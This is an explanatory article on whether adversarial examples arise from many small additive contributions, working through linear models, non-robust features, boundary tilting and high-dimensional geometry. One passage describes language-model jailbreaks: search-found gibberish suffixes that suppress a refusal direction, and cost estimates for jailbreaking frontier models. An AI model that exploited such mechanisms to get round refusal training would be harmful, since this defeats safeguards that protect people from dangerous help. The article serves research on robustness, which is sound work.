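# Can adversarial vulnerability be explained by sums of many weak contributions?

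## What is an adversarial input, and how could many small contributions explain it?

An adversarial input, often called an adversarial example, is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model errs or misbehaves, though a person would judge the input as before. The attacker changes only the image, sound or text given to the trained model, and the model's weights stay fixed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies such attacks as "evasion", separate from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data beforehand.

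The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved each number in the image up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When the network received only the added pattern, its top label was "nematode", at 8.2%, so it was not detecting a faint gibbon in the pattern. The wrong label results from the choice of up or down for each number, which the researchers computed from the network's gradient. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each number on the network's error.

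Language models also have adversarial inputs. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks are stories or role-play that a person could have written. Others are strings of near-gibberish, found by a search algorithm, that the attacker pastes after the request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied one such string on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refuses in three forms: as written, with the adversarial string at the end, and with a random string of the same length at the end. Each time they measured an internal signal that controls whether the model refuses. The signal was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with random strings attached,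 but with the adversarial string it fell to roughly the level of harmless requests. The effect therefore depended on which string was added. As in the panda case, a person would still recognize the original content, here a harmful request, despite the change to the input. This was one string on one model, so it is weak evidence about how other jailbreaks work.

### Scores, margins and budgets

A classifier does not produce a label directly. It computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. If $z_c$ is the logit for answer $c$, its probability is

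$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

When one answer's probability is divided by another's, the denominator cancels and leaves $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits. This is why researchers like to work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability and its alternative's. Contributions to a score add on the log-odds scale, so a contribution of a given size always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whereas it changes a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1.

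In the panda example, "panda" began with a probability of 57.7%, or log-odds of about +0.3. After the attack, all the answers other than "gibbon" shared 0.7%, so the log-odds of "panda" fell to about −5 or lower. An invisible change to the image had lowered them by more than five units.

The margin is the score for the original output minus the score for the best alternative. An attack succeeds when it brings the margin below zero. The panda attack went much further than necessary, leaving "gibbon" about five logits or more ahead of "panda".

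The same quantities work for refusals, because a chat model also produces logits, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Refusals tend to begin in a few stock ways, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of the tokens that open those phrases, called the total $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and took its log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

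The model is more likely than not to open with a refusal exactly when this number is above zero. The measure is a shortcut, since a reply can open with "I" and then go on to help, and they checked whole replies for their main results. But it expresses the model's tendency to refuse as a number that an attacker can lower.

The amount an attacker may change an input is usually limited by a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: the attacker replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$, where the size of $\delta$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$, and the attack succeeds if the label changes (an untargeted attack) or becomes one that the attacker chose in advance (a targeted attack). Two common measures of the size of $\delta$ are the largest change to any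 single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, and the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

One edit to an image can be larger than another when measured by the largest change to any single number, yet smaller when measured by Euclidean length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every number by one 8-bit step, 1/255, makes the largest change about 0.004, which is invisible, but the Euclidean length is about 1.5. Changing just one number in the original image from 0 to 1 gives a largest change of 1 and a length of 1. This second edit is 255 times bigger than the first by largest change, but smaller by length. The panda attack limited the largest change, which lets the attacker change every number slightly. Any explanation based on many small shifts will look most natural under that kind of limit,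 so it matters which limit an experiment used.

Text has no good equivalent of the perturbation budget used for images, because tokens are discrete and a suffix can be as long as the attacker likes. For deployed chat models, the budget could be measured in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

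### The additive account

One proposed explanation for all this is that a model's output score is a sum of many small contributions, and that an attacker who shifts a lot of them slightly in the same direction can reverse the total. Call it the additive account. Written for the margin $m$ of an input $x$, with a constant $b$ and $n$ contributions, it begins from

$$m(x) = b + c_1(x) + c_2(x) + \dots + c_n(x).$$

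A contribution $c_i$ may come from a pattern in the input, a neuron, an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between tokens) or a feature. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, often as a direction in its internal activations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature more loosely, as any function that takes an input and returns a number, such as how furry an image is. In the paper's framework, a two-way classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a class based on whether the total is positive or negative.

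An election works in a similar way. Suppose a candidate leads by 52 to 48 in an electorate of a million. If a rival campaign lowers each voter's chance of backing the leader by three percentage points, the expected result becomes 49 to 51, though the change in any one voter is hardly noticeable. The rival could instead bribe the official who announces the result, and then the voters would not matter. Most of the dispute is about whether attacks on neural networks resemble the campaign or the bribe.

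The account runs together four claims that can come apart:

- The sum claim: the output score is a sum of terms.
- The size claim: there are many terms, and each is small compared with the margin, so that removing any one of them would leave the answer unchanged.
- The independence claim: each term responds largely to its own trigger, whatever the other terms are doing.
- The attack claim: successful attacks work by shifting many terms at once in the same direction.

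A model's output is a sum of contributions almost by design. In an ordinary classifier, the last layer computes each logit by multiplying the activations below it by weights and adding the results. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every attention head and every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total (after a normalisation step that complicates the accounting a little). We therefore learn very little about why a model is vulnerable from the fact that its output is a sum, because the same is true of a model that resists attack.

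It also leaves the other claims open. If one of ten thousand terms supplies nine tenths of the margin, the size claim is false, and a sensible attacker would target that term. Independence can fail even when every term is small, because earlier layers compute the terms from the same input. If a hundred terms depend on one detector in an earlier layer, disabling that detector lowers all of them together. They are like a hundred voters in the election who all take their opinion from the same newspaper. Someone who measured only the last layer would see many small shifts in the same direction and might count them as support for the additive account, even though they all came from one detector.

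The attack claim can also fail on its own, because an attacker may find a strange input that makes just one contribution large, even if that contribution is small on every ordinary input.

Whether an attack consists of many small shifts also depends on where in the network we count them. The panda attack made tiny changes all over the image, but a single neuron could add them up and pass on one large change. An attack spread across 150,000 input numbers would then be concentrated in one term near the output. The claims about size and independence are therefore definite only once we say whether the terms are pixels, features, neurons or heads, and they may hold at one level and fail at the next.

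Different evidence therefore bears on different claims. The arithmetic of high-dimensional sums shows what the attack claim would predict if the sum and size claims were true. The size claim depends mostly on whether the small terms are real patterns in the data and whether training against attacks removes them. Overlap between stored features is a problem for the independence claim, because changing one feature then changes others. Researchers can test directly whether summing causes the vulnerability by using a network that combines its terms by some other rule. In language models, they can examine the size claim by measuring how much of a refusal passes through one component and how much through hundreds. They can also put several separate pressures into one prompt and check whether the effects add up, as the independence claim would suggest.

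### Where the idea came from

Sums of many small contributions fully explain the oldest attacks, which targeted linear models. NIST traces evasion attacks back to theoretical work in 1988 and then to 2004, when two groups showed that adversarial examples exist for linear spam filters. Such a filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is too high. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found that following gradients is an effective way to generate adversarial inputs. Szegedy's group showed that this worked on the deep networks that were then transforming image recognition.

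Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they behave too much like linear models, not because they are highly nonlinear, as people had first suspected. In a linear model with enough inputs, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. Shallow linear classifiers turned out to be vulnerable too, which supported the argument because nonlinearity can't explain their vulnerability.

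That left open what the small terms were. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many are non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They allowed that vulnerability might have other causes, and the question is still debated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in the way natural image features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

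Nelson Elhage and colleagues brought superposition into the discussion in 2022. They studied small networks that store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues have since connected this overlap to attacks on image classifiers. They say the overlap is enough to make a model vulnerable but do not claim it is necessary, and they doubt that any single explanation covers every case.

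Research on how jailbreaks work inside models picked up in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. That at first seems more like a single strong cause than a sum of many weak ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined refusal in finer detail, using sparse autoencoders to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted refusal directions from the newer models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on both multiple-choice questions and open-ended prompts.

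## Why can a sum withstand random noise and still fail against an attacker?

Random errors in a long sum mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose errors that all point the same way. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

$$s(x) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

If someone adds $\delta_i$ to each input, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Suppose that no $\delta_i$ may be larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every term then falls, and the score falls by

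$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon n \bar w,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average size of a weight. This is the linear argument of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the same however many inputs there are, but the fall in the score grows with $n$.

If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.01, an attacker can lower it by changing each input by 0.03 in the direction that reduces its term. Each term falls by only 0.0003, but the score falls by 3.0. If the score is a log-odds, this takes a classifier from 95% confidence to just under 50%.

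Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. The expected effect on the score is zero, and the typical leftover (the standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2} = 0.03 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 0.03.$$

That is a hundred times less than the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. When all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is $\sqrt n$. The chance that random signs change the sum by even a tenth as much as the attacker does is below 1 in $10^{21}$.

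The attacker does not need to know the weights exactly. If they guess 60% of the signs correctly, 6,000 terms move the score in the intended direction and 4,000 move it the other way. The score still shifts by 0.6, which is twenty times the typical random effect. This may be why adversarial inputs made for one model often fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a shallow linear classifier, the two models chose the same wrong digit in 84.6% of the cases where both erred.

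The same researchers also tried training networks on images with random noise added, but it hardly helped. Their attack fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of digits, and two networks, each trained with a different kind of noise, on 86.2% and 90.4%. The linear argument explains why, since random noise almost never contains an aligned change for the network to learn from.

### How the limit on the change matters

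The example limited how much any one input could change, and other limits give different results. The table shows the most an attacker can shift the score of the model above and of a second model, which puts a weight of 1 on a single input and ignores the rest. Both models' weights have a Euclidean length of 1.

| Limit on the change | 10,000 weights of 0.01 | A single weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
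| Every number may change by 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Euclidean length at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only one number may change, by up to 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Spreading the score over many small terms is a serious weakness if the attacker may change every pixel slightly. It makes no difference if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, and it protects the model if the attacker may change only one pixel. The additive explanation therefore depends partly on which changes we count as small.

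Goodfellow and colleagues limited how much any one pixel could change. They reasoned that a classifier should ignore differences smaller than one 8-bit step, because an image file discards them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this measure reasonable but arbitrary. It treats a change to one corner pixel as equal to the same change to every pixel, though a person would not see them as equal. Tanay and Griffin instead measured the Euclidean length of the change.

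When perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, an attack still changes the sum about $\sqrt n$ times as much as random noise of the same length, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space almost never lines up with a fixed one. This is true even if the fixed direction runs along a single pixel, so the effect doesn't depend on many small contributions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that with 10,000 inputs, the chance that a random direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the weights is at most about 4 in $10^{22}$.

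Real image classifiers behave similarly. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times longer than the shortest successful attack, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If an attacker may use only $m$ randomly chosen directions, the attack must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times longer than the shortest unrestricted one. On four networks for digits and photographs, with $m$ as low as a hundredth of $d$, the measured factor was on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times longer than the shortest one, a change that may still be invisible in a large photograph.

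A model's error rate in noise can also be used to estimate how far an attacker must move an image to cause an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers a model that errs on a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel. If the model's boundary is flat, it should have an error at a distance of about $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the original image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1%, the distance is $2.3\sigma$. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a length of about $388\sigma$. So a model that withstands noise 99% of the time can have an error about 170 times closer to the original than the noisy images it handles correctly. The prediction is rough for individual images. For one image, the formula gave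 0.081 and the nearest error found was at 0.159. For another, it gave 0.246 and the nearest error found was at 0.189.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that a trained model would rely on weak terms because together they can be more accurate than anything else available.

Their model is a made-up classification task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

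Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 100, to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03 in the direction of the label. The average therefore has the right sign 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shift is small compared with the ordinary noise of 1 in each feature, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. Averaging then gives the right label 0.13% of the time. If the shifts had random signs instead, they would lower accuracy by about 0.002 percentage points. The strong feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, keeps its sign under either kind of shift.

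A cleverer classifier cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if any classifier, linear or not, has an error rate of at most $q$ on this task, then its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,q$$

when the attacker may shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs gets at most 19% right under attack, and one that is 99.87% accurate gets at most about 2.6%.

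In the proof, the attacker starts with an input whose label is $+1$ and whose strong feature is correctly $+1$, then shifts its weak features until they follow exactly the distribution for the label $-1$. The result looks just like an unaltered input with the label $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. Unaltered inputs of this kind make up 2.5% of the data, so a very accurate classifier has to answer $-1$ on nearly all of them, and it then gives the same, now wrong, answer to the shifted input.

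The theorem assumes that the task has no other feature that is both reliable and hard to shift. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people may classify ordinary images both accurately and robustly. If so, a network would not have to use weak features, though it could still use them because they improve its accuracy.

The model also assumes that the noise in the weak features is independent, and their average would be much less accurate without this. If every pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01 in its noise, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 instead of 0.01, because shared noise does not average out. It would then be right only 62% of the time. The attacker's shift of 0.06 would be unchanged, because it does not depend on the noise being independent.

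In the same paper, the researchers ran a small test on real data, training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 7s with each pixel as a feature. They ranked the pixels by how strongly each correlated with the label, trained on only the strongest, and then added progressively weaker ones. Beyond a certain point, the extra pixels raised accuracy on ordinary digits but lowered it under attack, as the model predicts. Some of the weakest correlations were probably chance patterns in a limited training set, which an ordinary classifier also gives weight to.

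### Forty votes out of ten thousand

A majority vote is also a sum. Suppose 10,001 voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin. The winner leads by about 80 votes on average. Switching one vote from the winner to the loser cuts the lead by two, so switching about 40 votes, or 0.4% of the total, is typically enough to reverse the result. An attacker who can choose 40 votes to switch can reverse about 58% of such elections, and one who can choose 100 can reverse about 95%.

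Random changes have far less effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the old votes and the new ones, the chance that the result changes is close to $\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho$, a formula given in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010). Changing 40 votes at random gives a $\rho$ of 0.992 and reverses about 4% of elections. Reversing a quarter of them takes about 1,460 random changes.

Majority voting resists random changes about as well as a rule of this kind can. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem, which states roughly that no other even-handed rule does better in a large electorate, provided that no voter has much influence. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) notes that one voter's influence in a majority vote among $n$ voters is of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,001 voters, any given voter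 decides the result about 0.8% of the time.

A dictatorship, in which one voter decides the result, is even harder to change by accident than a majority vote. Forty random changes would include the dictator's vote only 0.4% of the time, but an attacker needs to change only that vote. Since a dictatorship also withstands noise and fails under attack, we cannot infer from this behavior that a model adds up many small terms, and we need predictions that differ between the two cases.

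### What the additive account predicts

The arithmetic above gives five:

1. Attacks are spread over many terms. In the example with 10,000 inputs, restoring any 100 of them to their original values would undo only 1% of the attack.
2. Weak terms raise accuracy and vulnerability together. With weak features of mean 0.03, averaging 100 of them is right 62% of the time, 1,000 of them 83%, and 10,000 of them 99.87%. After a shift of 0.06 in each, the figures are 38%, 17% and 0.13%.
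3. Removing the weak terms costs accuracy. A classifier that used only the strong feature would fall from 99.87% to 95% on ordinary inputs.
4. Separate pushes add. If one change lowers the log-odds by 1 and another, made to different inputs, lowers them by 2, both together should lower them by 3. Two attacks that fail separately can then succeed together.
5. Small margins flip first. In the linear example, a score of 1 flips after changes of just over 0.01 per input, and a score of 3 needs changes three times as large.

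The prediction about separate pushes relies most on the independence claim, so it is the most likely to fail if features overlap. The prediction about margins does the least to distinguish this explanation from others, because almost any explanation implies that borderline cases flip first. It is useful only if we compare how large a push each margin can withstand.

There is some evidence that accuracy and vulnerability rise together. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smaller adversarial changes could fool the more accurate ones. By its fitted curve, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the change needed by about two thirds, measured by the largest change to any single pixel value. But the networks also differed in design, so the trend does not show that weak terms caused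 it. Showing that requires finding the weak patterns and training on them separately, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

### Does a larger input make a model easier to attack?

Tanay and Griffin make the most direct objection to the linear argument. They say that the attacker's effect grows with the number of inputs, but so does the score. If the weights and pixel values stay similar, doubling the number of inputs doubles both, so the attacker gains no advantage.

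They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. They had to change the small images by a Euclidean length of 4.6 and the large ones by 31 to make it misclassify 99% of the digits. Both lengths amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the enlarged images were no easier to attack even though they had about 50 times as many pixels.

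The objection is correct, and it also applies to the model of Tsipras and colleagues. An attacker has to shift each weak feature by $\eta$ to cancel their average, whether there are a hundred features or a million. A larger input matters indirectly, because it lets a classifier succeed with weaker features. A classifier that averages 100 features needs a mean of 0.3 in each to be right 99.87% of the time. With 10,000 features it needs 0.03, and with a million it needs 0.003. Vulnerability then depends on how weak the useful features are compared with their noise. The number of inputs matters only if the extra ones carry new, weak and fairly independent information, and enlarging an image of a digit by interpolation adds almost none.

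A theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) supports this reading. They enlarged images of digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness, per pixel, stays the same. But ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. They attributed this to the training process because classifiers trained against attacks followed the theorem closely. They also found that small colour photographs (3,072 numbers per image) were far easier to attack than enlarged digits of almost the same size (3,136 numbers).

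Natural photographs do gain detail at higher resolution, so the additive account allows networks to be more vulnerable on larger photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked many kinds of network at each size. The higher the resolution, the smaller the change needed for a given attack success rate. This result fits the additive account, but they did not test whether the extra vulnerability came from weak patterns in the fine detail. They also leave open whether the cause lies in the data and its geometry or in the design of the networks.

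### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear model with many inputs can have no adversarial inputs. They made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite shade, which would change a person's answer too. The model adds up about 5,000 small terms, one for each pixel in the right half. But each of those pixels identifies the class perfectly by itself, so no term is weak compared with its noise.

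Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If two groups of points lie on a tabletop with an upright sheet of glass between them, the glass can lean until it is almost flat without changing which points are on which side, because all the points are at table height. Every point is then very close to the glass, measured straight up or down. In the same way, a classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary. Its accuracy hardly changes, but a tiny push in that direction can then move an image across the boundary.

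The tilt is the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In one worked example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the data.

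Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and forced the classifier to fit every training image, the tilt reached about 87 degrees, and the changes that fooled it became faint and noise-like, as in attacks on deep networks. With proper regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting), the tilt was about 3 degrees. They suggested that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

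A tilted linear boundary is still a sum, so the tilt explanation also allows an attack to spread over many terms and its separate pushes to add up. If the vulnerable directions come from overfitting, removing them should leave accuracy on new data unchanged or better, whereas under the additive account, removing useful weak terms lowers that accuracy. Vulnerability does not require much tilt. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier that averages the weak features is only about 17 degrees from the line between the class averages, and it still fails under attack with unlimited training data.

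Training against attacks could work by removing weak terms or, as *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures, by removing the decision boundary's tilt, so its success alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The useful measurement is how much the training lowers ordinary accuracy, and whether that loss persists when there is plenty of data.

### Concentration of measure

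Some researchers think attacks would succeed against almost any imperfect classifier, whether or not it adds up small terms. They argue from a geometrical fact called concentration of measure. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point is close to any region that covers half the surface. Even a region that covers 1% is close to most points. If that region is the set of inputs a model misclassifies, most correctly classified inputs are close to an error.

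In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved for a simple task that even rare errors must be close to typical points in high dimensions. The task is to classify points as belonging to one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. If a model is right on a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$ in $n$ dimensions. For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.1. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

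*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the argument to many other spaces, where a classifier with a fixed error rate such as 1% cannot be robust. If this explained attacks on real models, how a model combined its terms would not matter, and deleting the weak ones would help only if it made the model more accurate. The additive account predicts that how a model combines its terms does matter, and that deleting the weak ones can help even if accuracy does not improve.

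The additive account does fit another network trained on the spheres, though. This network computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates and compares it with 1. It makes no errors if every weight lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million test points because the effects of the wrong weights cancelled out. An attacker could undo this cancellation by moving a point along the badly weighted coordinates. With unlimited training data, all 500 weights came out right and the network had no adversarial inputs, so a sum of many terms can be completely robust.

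Concentration arguments assume that data spread widely over the input space, but real images do not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes the usual guarantees vacuous. Their attacks still became easier as resolution rose. The linear argument is strongest when the limit is on the largest change to any pixel. Under that limit, for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* is of little use unless the class fills a very small share of the space.

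*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a geometrical explanation based on the model's classes rather than the data. It attributes vulnerability to the very large number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, and proposes that robustness requires reducing that number. This need not conflict with the additive account, because a linear model that accepts every input above a certain score accepts a half-space, which extends in every dimension.

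### Curved boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues first suggested in 2013 that adversarial inputs might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the input space, caused by the strong nonlinearity of deep networks. If so, an attack should work only at particular spots, and a slightly longer step in the same direction could leave the pocket and restore the right answer. Two steps that each worked separately might cancel when combined.

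Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 steadily along an attack direction and plotted the logits for all ten digits. The plots were straight lines with a few bends, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range. That is strong evidence that adversarial examples are not confined to tiny pockets, at least for that network. However, deep networks are not exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided the line between an image and its adversarial version into the many stretches on which the network is exactly linear. Attack directions crossed more of these stretches than random directions did, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

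Bends in the network's response between the original image and the adversarial one falsify the strict version of the linear explanation, which treats the network as a single linear function along that whole path. But small pushes can still add up as long as the slope stays roughly constant over the length of the attack. A line with a hundred slight bends can be nearly straight, because the number of bends doesn't measure how much the slope changes.

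Plots of decision boundaries are easy to misread on this point, because a boundary can be flat in nearly every direction and still curve sharply in the few that an attacker uses. Fawzi and colleagues plotted boundaries in planes containing one attack direction and one random direction, and the boundaries looked nearly flat. Gilmer and colleagues found that their network's boundary was almost a perfect circle in a plane of two random directions but badly distorted in planes containing attack directions. A more direct test is to combine two attack directions and compare the fall in the log-odds with the sum of their separate effects.

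## Are the small contributions real patterns in the data?

The linear argument explains how weak terms can add up, but not why a trained network would contain them. If many of these terms are non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, the network learns them because they help it label new images correctly.

Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation, by contrast, implies that the vulnerable directions reflect accidents of the training data and should not help a network classify new images. One can test the two explanations by training a network on the fragile patterns alone and checking whether it recognises ordinary photographs.

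### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues begin with a task that has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. They rescale each feature's value, $f(x)$, so that over the whole dataset it has mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ and their labels $y$. Furriness, for example, is useful for telling dogs from trucks. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change the attacker may make:

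$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$. A useful, non-robust feature has $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition even with $\gamma = 0$, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Ordinary training selects features for usefulness, whether or not they are robust, so a network should learn both robust and non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues assume that a classifier is a weighted sum of features, so their experiments could not test whether adversarial vulnerability comes from summing many weak contributions.

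### Filtering the training images

Features can't be deleted directly from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues filtered them using an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training photograph, say of a frog, they picked another at random, say of a ship. They adjusted the ship photograph's pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer nearly matched those for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". The features the robust network responds to now match the frog's. Everything else comes from a randomly chosen picture, so it doesn't help predict the label.

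They called the result a robust dataset. They built a non-robust dataset the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. Its images mostly still look like the ship, though the label is "frog". They then trained new networks on each dataset by ordinary methods and tested them on the original test photographs of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. The attacks in the table limit the Euclidean length of the change to each image.

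| Training | Ordinary test images | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. Training on the non-robust dataset gave 87.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, even though most of the dataset's images look mislabelled to a person.

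The robustness gained by filtering has not held up well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues retested networks trained on robust datasets, using AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. Against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, accuracy was between 14% and 19%, depending on which robust network had filtered the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, but a network trained normally on a robust dataset kept only 2.0%.

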